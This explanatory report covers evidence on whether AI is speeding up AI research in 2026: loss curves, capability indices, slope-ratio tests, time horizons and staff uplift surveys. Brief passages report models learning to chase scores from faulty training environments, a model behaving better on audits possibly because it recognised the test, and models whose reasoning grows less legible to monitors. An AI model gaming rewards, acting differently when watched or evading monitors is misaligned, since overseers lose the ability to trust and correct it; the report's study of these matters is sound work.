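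If the same held for the leading companies, freezing pretraining loss would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could easily be smaller, since a company that could no longer improve its pretraining would put more effort into everything else. It could also be larger, because developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, a source of post-training gains that frontier companies don't have. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies.

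### From loss to effective compute

Anthropic originally defined its acceleration threshold in terms of effective compute, so it would be useful to convert a loss curve into that unit. The simplest way is to ignore the irreducible loss, or floor. The scaling law then gives

growth in effective compute = (old loss / new loss)^(1/α)

where α is the scaling exponent of the baseline method. For the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, the ratio is about 1.2. If α is 0.05, effective compute grew by 1.2 to the power of 20, or about 37-fold with the unrounded ratio. If α is 0.1, it grew only about 6-fold. These exponents are illustrative, and nothing in the loss curve itself shows which is closer to the truth.

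Adding a floor changes the result even more, because the formula then uses the ratio between the reducible parts of the loss.

| Assumed floor | Growth if α is 0.05 | Growth if α is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.3 | 280-fold | 17-fold |
| 0.5 | 9,000-fold | 95-fold |

The uncertainty inside a laboratory should be smaller than the table suggests, because researchers fit the floor and the exponent to the same training runs, so a higher floor comes with a higher exponent. At a loss of 0.91, for example, a curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.05 is as steep as one with a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.11. The first implies 37-fold growth in effective compute and the second about 60-fold. An outsider who takes an exponent from a published paper and guesses the floor doesn't get this reduction in uncertainty.

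Anthropic's 2025 baseline gives a reason to distrust the lower figures in the table. It assumed that compute and pretraining algorithms together raised effective compute about 12-fold a year, which would mean growth of more than 8,000-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026. Either the floor is high, or the exponent for OpenAI's code is very low, or OpenAI's pretraining advanced much more slowly than Anthropic assumed for the field. The last explanation is plausible given the long flat stretch before 2026, but it is probably not sufficient by itself.

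The acceleration is easier to estimate than the total growth, because the exponent cancels out. The growth rate of effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, is

yearly fall in loss / (α × reducible loss)

These estimates use typical losses of 0.91 before February 2026 and 0.82 afterwards, along with the yearly falls that METR found. With no floor, effective compute grew 1.6-fold a year before the bend and 45-fold a year after it if α is 0.05, or 1.3-fold and 7-fold if α is 0.1. In both cases growth became about eight times as fast on a logarithmic scale. With a floor of 0.5, it became about nine times as fast.

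This is far above the factor of two in Anthropic's threshold, but it covers only one company's pretraining and uses an unusually slow period as the baseline. If OpenAI concentrated on reasoning models for two years and then returned to pretraining, its curve could have bent sharply without any help from AI.

To calculate effective scaling properly, outsiders would need the scaling curve of a fixed baseline method, tested on the same text as the newer models and preferably measured down to a loss close to that of today's models. They would also need to know when each company finished each model, since companies can release models months after finishing them.

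That would be enough to estimate the total growth in pretraining's effective compute. To work out how much of the growth came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods, outsiders would also need to know the compute used for each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for OpenAI's plot with training operations on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That plot would still leave out post-training, so someone would have to estimate how much extra pretraining compute would produce the same gains as reinforcement learning. For example, o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o, so converting loss into effective compute shows no gain between them.

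### Comparing laboratories

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss of 0.225 does not mean that its model predicts text better than OpenAI's, which has a loss of 0.732.

Loss per token is hard to compare between companies because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 225. If one model's tokeniser splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 333, their losses per token are 0.9 and about 0.68. The lower figure is already at the edge of the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that a limit on loss per token would put Anthropic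 closer to the limit than OpenAI, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word.

This problem is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had not proposed a specific rule and could adjust for it. Agreeing on which text to test on is harder, because a company that trains mostly on code will do well on code, and a public test set could leak into training data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset and use it to test every company.

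### Loss as a limit

Pachocki published OpenAI's curve as part of a proposal to pace AI development. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would wait at each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone before setting the next one. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki also wants shared norms for testing models in the 0.68 to 0.7 range and for challenging the safety arguments for them. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

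Pretraining loss summarises broad ability in one number and saturates more slowly than most benchmarks. It can give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when a dangerous model may still be easier to stop. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a threshold. The first is that it does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning.

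A developer can also easily make loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate decays towards the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or neglect the format used in the test data. These changes need not make the finished product worse, and customers do not pay for low pretraining loss. By contrast, a company that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

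Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some text that really occurs. Auditors would notice that, but a subtler change could also be effective. If a developer made its model reserve 5 per cent of its probability for a symbol that never appears, every real continuation would get 95 per cent of its former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. On OpenAI's scale, this increase would hide more than two years of progress at the pre-2026 pace, and a little fine-tuning could reverse it.

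Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain models to uncover hidden ability. They admit it may be unclear what counts as gaming if a company has an honest reason to adopt a new training objective. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that a company could easily sabotage its score on a known dataset.

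The third drawback is that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller, cheaper base models. They could also move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the limit would not apply. Kaplan considers this shift more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and with intense training, a mistake in any one of them can teach a model to chase scores habitually. Some recently reported incidents involved such faulty environments.

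Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it noticed the test. The models also differ mainly in size, so a more direct test would compare a small model that had a lot of reinforcement learning with an equally capable large model that had little.

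Better pretraining also carries risks, because as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat less legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that monitors can improve along with the models they monitor. A reader in the thread *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) doubts that monitors will keep up, because Anthropic trains its monitors separately and they may not benefit from advances in reinforcement learning. The evidence so far supports Kaplan's claim that limiting only pretraining is risky, but it does not support the general conclusion that better pretraining is the safer way to increase capability.

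A limit on loss would also leave companies free to discover better training methods without using them. If the limit ended, or someone stole those methods, progress could jump. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post, would rather limit companies' compute or delay the deployment of new models. Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI down builds up some unused potential like this. They also worry that today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a limit on loss, because it would gain some time and give the industry a standard it could improve.

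Others also welcomed the measure more than the limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus was unsure whether it was the right metric for pacing, but thought it much better than compute, because much of AI's acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Lorica wants at least as much attention paid to how much of the work of developing models is done by AI, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

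Under Kaplan's counter-proposal, companies would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how much people still take part in it. The plan also relies on the outside evaluators and waiting period that Amodei had proposed. It covers much more of what matters than loss does, but it is less simple than a single number. Companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures give conflicting results, as loss and the AECI did for GPT-4.5 and o3.

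## Capability trends and tests for a bend

Pretraining loss leaves out most of what post-training adds, so the rate at which finished models improve has to be measured from test results. A single benchmark isn't enough, because bad and very bad models both score close to zero, good and very good models both score close to 100 per cent, and models now improve so fast that they spend little time in between.

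### How an index joins many tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models and benchmarks on one scale with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores climb as ability passes the difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit better scores 73 per cent, and a model two units better scores 88 per cent.

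The researchers combined results from about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. Their method can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as another model shares a test with each. Suppose model A scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50 per cent on a hard one. A third model scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on the hard one. These scores put its ability two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is three units harder and B is three units better than A. If the third model had scored 38 per cent on the hard benchmark, perhaps because some questions had leaked into its training data, the gap between A and B would shrink to two and a half units.

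The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary zero point and unit, which Epoch AI sets so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks link the public data to Anthropic's, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

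Scores for the strongest models are uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough for them. When a model is near a benchmark's ceiling, a few wrongly marked questions could change its estimated ability substantially. With a slope of 1, a rise from 98 to 99 per cent raises the estimate as much as a rise from 50 to 67 per cent. Older models can also have wide intervals. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 an interval of 115 to 133 on the ECI, compared with 144 to 149 for o3.

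### What a steady rise stands for

Under the Rosetta Stone equation, the index rises in a straight line if effective compute grows by the same factor every year, and doubling the pace of that growth doubles the slope. Analysts therefore treat a steady rise in the index as a sign of steady effective scaling and an upward bend as a sign of acceleration.

The slope of the capability line no longer tracks effective scaling if the number of points gained by multiplying compute by a given factor changes. Estimates of that number from different model families range from 0.12 to 0.20 on the paper's scale. A shift from the low value to the high one would make the line 1.7 times as steep without any change in effective scaling. The line can also steepen if models think longer before answering or are tuned more heavily for benchmarks.

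The shape of the scale is an assumption. Stretching the whole scale evenly does not change the ratio of two slopes, but stretching only its upper part does. If real scores follow a different curve from the one in the formula, the formula could create a false bend in the trend or hide a real one.

### The slope ratio

The usual test divides the recent slope of the trend by its earlier slope. When the evidence for a bend is a single strong model, the result depends largely on where the analyst chooses to start the recent period.

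Suppose an index rises by 12 points a year, or 3 points every three months, until the last model gains 9 points in three months. That model is then 6 points above the old trend line.

| Start of the recent period | Gain since then | Recent slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before the end | 9 | 36 | 3 |
| 6 months before the end | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| 12 months before the end | 18 | 18 | 1.5 |

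All three ratios are correct descriptions of the same data. In general,

slope ratio = 1 + excess points / (old slope × length of the recent period in years)

Letting a computer choose the break that fits best would not help here. It would choose the latest one, which gives the largest ratio.

### The bend of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024. It also found a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models.

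April looks too early, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning models until September. A sudden jump in the scores could explain the early date. Suppose the index rises by 6 points a year, jumps by 4 points in September and then rises by 14 points a year. If an analyst fits two straight lines that have to meet, the lines cross half a year before the jump. A fitted break date can therefore be several months away from the event that caused it.

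Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the bend more thoroughly, using four measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Sign of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Strong |
| METR's 50 per cent time horizon, as a logarithm | Software tasks, by the time they take people | Strong |
| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics tests, joined by item response theory | Strong |
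| WeirdML index | Coding with five attempts and no outside tools | None |

A company that releases models more often can seem to progress faster, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first version kept only models that beat every earlier score, and the second kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each date, and the fourth connected successive records with straight lines. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

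Epoch AI then compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the results of models up to six months ahead, then added another observation and repeated. On the three measures that accelerated, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

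For any one measure, several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well as two straight lines. Two straight lines describe a single change of pace, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve describes progress that keeps speeding up. The difference matters because Anthropic's current wording of the threshold requires that further acceleration seem likely, and the data to April 2026 were not enough to determine whether it was.

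WeirdML might show that the acceleration was narrow, because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working within its tight limits on attempts and tools. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a bend reliably.

### Time horizons

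METR's time horizon avoids some of the problems of an index because it is measured in human working time, so a doubling is supposed to mean the same thing at any length. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, and later estimated about three and a half months for newer models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024 but had only six data points to support it. METR confirmed the speed-up only after it had results for 2025 models.

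However, some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Progress would have seemed to speed up while models were crossing the easier range. If this happened before 2024, it inflated the earlier trend, and the acceleration since then is larger than the doubling times suggest.

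The human times are uncertain as well. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, and for tasks that nobody completed it relies on estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the slope. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for long tasks would then be too short compared with the times for short ones.

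By November 2026, frontier AI capabilities had become difficult to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at abilities relevant to AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to test.

### A baseline that ends where the bend begins

Anthropic's 2025 threshold was a factor of two over the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. That period ends almost exactly where Epoch AI's fitted acceleration starts, so everything that reasoning models added counted as a departure from the average. On the ECI, the new pace was 1.9 times the old one using Epoch AI's date for the change, or 2.3 times using its comparison of reasoning models with earlier ones.

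The ECI is only a rough check on that baseline, since Epoch AI's trend starts with GPT-3.5 in 2022. But it indicates that progress could have reached the numerical trigger, or come very close, by 2025, even though AI had not automated research. Coding agents in 2024 could do little of a researcher's work, and people had invented the new training method. The second baseline in the July 2026 wording addresses this problem, as long as the reasoning era counts as progress without significant AI contributions.

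### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had previously used a set of research tasks to show that its models were well below the threshold. It could no longer do so because the models just before Mythos Preview had already passed the marks it had set based on top human performance. In one task, speeding up a model-training program fourfold counted as four to eight hours of expert work. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold speed-up and Mythos Preview a 52-fold one. Anthropic introduced a slope-ratio test in Mythos Preview's system card, the technical documentation it published in April 2026.

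The test takes each Claude model's highest AECI score under any setting and drops models that did not beat their predecessors. It then fits one straight line before a chosen break and another after it. Anthropic placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

To check the result, the company removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and the ratio stayed relatively stable. It also recalculated the index as of each past release to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. The choice of benchmarks remained the largest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths.

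Most of the range from 1.86 to 4.3 probably comes from one number, Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier trend. The Claude models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Anthropic later calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. With those figures, the formula above gives a ratio of 3.6 if the recent period is two months and about 1.9 if it is six. The three published fits are therefore much closer to one observation than to three independent findings.

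Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace of progress:

1. Interviews with the people involved traced the gains it could identify to human research, with no significant help from the AI models of the time.
2. The slope reflects the work that produced Mythos Preview, so any credit due to AI belongs to earlier models.
3. Staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity uplift, which by Anthropic's estimates would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two.
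4. Early claims that the model had made major research contributions shrank when somebody checked them.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic kept the details confidential and shared more of them only with outside reviewers. The argument about timing is correct for one model, but it could be used to excuse every new model, because a trend always reflects help from earlier systems. The argument is weaker now that the threshold covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has seen. Anthropic also acknowledges that its checks on early claims had a built-in bias, because it followed up positive claims. Such checks can correct exaggerated contributions but cannot find ones that nobody noticed.

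Anthropic saw the index mainly as a way to rule out acceleration. It reasoned that if overall capability progress is not accelerating, AI cannot be accelerating it. This holds only if the other sources of progress are steady, because AI could otherwise be offsetting a slowdown in them. The company concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

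### Models since April

Claude Opus 4.7, the next model, was only 1 point above the old line. It did not beat Mythos Preview, so it had no effect on the slope ratio under the test's rules. Its closeness to the old line weakly favoured a one-off jump, though a less capable model is poor evidence about the frontier.

The case for acceleration was stronger for the summer's models. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covered its models as of July 15, rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low. METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The fuller study behind that view, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used scores for unreleased models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative but left in the AECI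 trend.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

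A jump at Mythos Preview cannot produce all of this by itself, but a jump combined with a smaller change of slope could. If the index had kept its old slope of 13.6 points a year and made a one-time gain of 5.8 points, it would have risen by 19.4 points in the year from October 2025, or 1.4 times the old pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph, in which the line after the break climbs by about 29 points a year. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data nearly as well.

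These two versions give almost the same total for the past year but different forecasts. In the first, Anthropic is moving at about the doubled pace that is the threshold in its policy. In the second, the underlying pace is well short of double, and a one-time gain accounts for the rest of the year's progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but that interpretation depends on the steeper trend continuing.

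The latest data point slightly supports a bend. In the figures Kaplan published on December 4, the unreleased November model scores 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in the autumn. A gain of that size would take six months at the old slope and just under three at 29 points a year. However, Anthropic may have finished Fable 5.2 well before releasing it, so the interval between the two models is uncertain.

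### Competing explanations

Six things could bend the trend, and they predict somewhat different curves.

| Explanation | What should follow the bend | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A return to the old line | More models and harder benchmarks |
| Catching up | A slowdown once the company takes the lead | Scores for every developer |
| One-off jump in compute | A step, then the old slope | Training compute for each model |
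| Choice of benchmarks | A bend on some sets of tests only | Refits without each family of tests, and tasks that are hard to score automatically |
| New training method | A step or a steeper line, with no further speed-up | When each developer adopted the method, and how much compute it spent on it |
| AI-driven research | A slope that keeps rising as models improve | Records of how much AI contributed to each advance |

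In April, noise was a serious possible explanation for the apparent acceleration. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one data point should barely change the best estimate of a trend. Several strong models have followed, so noise is now a weak explanation.

Todd also suggested that Anthropic, which had lagged on the ECI, might have caught up. In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The AECI was rising at about 29 points a year, and if 4 of those points came from closing the gap, excluding them would lower the slope ratio from 1.9 to roughly 1.6. Catching up may therefore explain some of the acceleration, but not most of it.

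METR found a smaller acceleration, a ratio of 1.4, when it included models from every developer. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch AI's public index agrees fairly well with the lower figure. An earlier estimate put the index's trend for frontier reasoning models at 14 points a year, and Ivanov cites 16.6 for the current one. Both estimates start in September 2024. If the earlier one covered about half of the time since then, the second half ran at roughly 19 points a year, or 1.4 times the pace of the first. The 2025 definition was about the most capable model in the world, so the industry-wide ratio would have applied.

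A surge in compute could easily have produced the jump at Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that one ECI point takes about 15 per cent more effective compute. If that holds for the AECI, the 5.8-point jump would have taken only 2.2 times as much, and Todd inferred from Mythos Preview's price that the model might be about five times as large as its predecessor. Such a surge brings later progress forward and cannot be repeated every few months. But METR examined Anthropic's compute data and, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

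Benchmark choice is harder to dismiss. The low end of METR's range, 1.1, means at least one defensible analysis found almost no bend. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work could be slower, and an index built from such tasks would not show it.

The most interesting alternative explanation is a new training method. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, argued after METR's report that OpenAI's trend bent once, in 2024, and Anthropic's bent once, in late 2025, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Two speedups would have made progress four times as fast as before reasoning models. On this view, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both bends, with the effect appearing at Anthropic a year later.

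Epoch AI's published scores make it possible to check the first part of this argument.

| Developer and period | ECI at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to August 2024) | 125.8 to 128.9 | 2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o to o1 (August to December 2024) | 128.9 to 142.3 | 37 |
| OpenAI, o1 to GPT-5.2 (December 2024 to December 2025) | 142.3 to 152.0 | 10 |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (July 2023 to October 2024) | 119.2 to 134.1 | 12 |
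| Anthropic, updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 (October 2024 to November 2025) | 134.1 to 149.9 | 15 |

Most of OpenAI's acceleration came from a 13-point jump in just over four months. Progress before that jump may look slower than it was because GPT-4's score is so uncertain. Anthropic had no comparable break in 2024. So far this fits nostalgebraist's account.

However, Anthropic already had reasoning models well before its own bend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and gained 7.5 points in four months. The later acceleration would then have to come from a large increase in the scale of reinforcement learning. That is possible, and Anthropic could confirm or refute it by publishing how much compute it used on reinforcement learning for each model. METR's account is also consistent with this, since METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025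 than they do now.

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, according to Cotra and Denain. A late arrival of reasoning training would not explain this other bend of the past year, because pretraining loss excludes reinforcement learning. Two companies therefore sped up within about four months of each other, on quite different measures. AI help with research is a natural explanation for both, but OpenAI's return to pretraining after two years of concentrating on reasoning would explain its speedup equally well.

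The trend after a break best distinguishes AI-driven research from other causes. A new method or a larger computer raises the pace of progress to a new steady rate, whereas the feedback loop from AI-driven research should keep raising it, making the line curve upwards. One year of data after the break is too little to tell a steeper straight line from the start of a curve.

### How long detection takes

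*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months in simulated data. The simulations had a single abrupt change in pace and many benchmark results. The paper acknowledges that a real acceleration might be gradual and require different methods to detect.

Detecting a bend takes longer with real models. If an index normally rises by 12 points a year, a doubled pace puts the best model 3 points above the old trend line after three months and 6 points above it after six. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.2 extended from 3 points below its score to 5 points above. A model released after three months would therefore be very weak evidence of a faster pace, and one released after six months would be suggestive. Distinguishing a jump from a change of slope would take at least one later model.

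Short recent periods also magnify small errors. If the recent period lasts two months, an error of 2 points in the last score changes the slope by 12 points a year, which is enough to double the trend or erase it. Over a full year, the same error changes the slope by only 2 points a year.

Anthropic's own case is an example of this delay. METR dates the change of pace to October 2025. Anthropic first reported a bend six months later and attributed it to human research. Thirteen months after the change, METR published an estimate that the pace had doubled and provisionally credited most of the current acceleration to AI. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace would have made more than two years of ordinary progress. Outsiders working from released models would have had to wait even longer. They could detect a bend sooner if developers reported when they finished each model and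 how much compute it took, and if somebody kept writing tests that the best models still fail.

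## Measurements of AI's contribution inside the laboratories

A doubled pace of progress meets Anthropic's acceleration threshold only if automation is plausibly a main cause. A capability trend alone cannot establish that, so the evidence has to come from what AI systems do inside the companies and how much they speed up the work there. Nearly all the detailed public figures come from Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether AI speeds up research at OpenAI or Google DeepMind by a similar amount.

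### Asking the staff

By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for that month's Risk Report. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

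One of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original May review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR dropped the objection from the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the model had a 40 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have reported unanimity. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 per cent, or letting staff write in any percentage.

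The survey's framing also favoured reassuring answers. Anthropic put ASL-4 in the title, told staff at the start that it would use the survey to rule that level in or out, and placed the most important question under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". It then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries of those conversations, but following up only with this group can turn worrying answers into reassuring ones and not the reverse.

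Sixteen people are also too few to rule out substantial disagreement among their colleagues. Even if all sixteen had been chosen at random from Anthropic's researchers and had said no, up to 17 per cent of their colleagues could have disagreed (at 95 per cent confidence). The survey for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview had 18 participants, which lowers that upper limit only to 15 per cent.

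Anthropic used the survey to support its argument that a model unable to replace a junior researcher could not automate research, and that the risk was therefore low. METR's most important objection was that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress might then accelerate enormously without AI having fully replaced anyone. A survey about replacing staff therefore helps to assess the threshold's substitution test but not its acceleration test.

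METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science.

### What a fourfold uplift would mean

Anthropic also polled 130 employees across its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark thought the true gain was somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

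A fourfold uplift could mean several things, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains. AI could be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, or as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less. The figure could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This last measure would exaggerate the benefit if staff did some of the work only because AI made it quick.

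Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculated what the first of these would imply for the pace of progress. It assumes that software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute for experiments to the power 0.45, and that software accounts for two-thirds of all AI progress. If everyone works four times as fast, software progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times. The overall speed-up is then

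⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

On these assumptions, doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 5.3-fold. The figure is about 8-fold under a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic wrote that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40-fold, which Redwood Research found very hard to believe. The figure is about 39-fold under a simple growth model if help from AI resembles hiring more people. Anthropic may have been using "uplift" in that sense, but it did not publish its reasoning.

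Redwood Research itself estimated, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast. The same formula gives overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Both figures are below a doubling. If Redwood Research came to believe in a fourfold speed-up, its median forecast for the automation of coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away, mainly because the models would have to be more capable than it had thought.

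By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12-fold from internal models. That uplift would almost triple the pace under Redwood Research's formula, but METR measured roughly a doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, suggests that the results differ because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra guesses that a doubled pace now requires about a tenfold uplift. The staff could also be overestimating the uplift, as developers did when METR tested them.

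### Counting code

Counts of activity, such as the amount of code merged, don't rely on people's estimates of their own productivity. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

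The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up work. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* says the share has some predictive value, at least for merged code, but recommends it mainly because it is easier to measure than the total speed-up. The share also has little room left to rise. The share that people still write is more informative, because a fall from 20 to 10 per cent would halve the code they have to write by hand.

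Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to convert the eightfold rise into an uplift for researchers. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, every line of code is as useful as before, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This result barely changes with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily coding can replace other parts of research.

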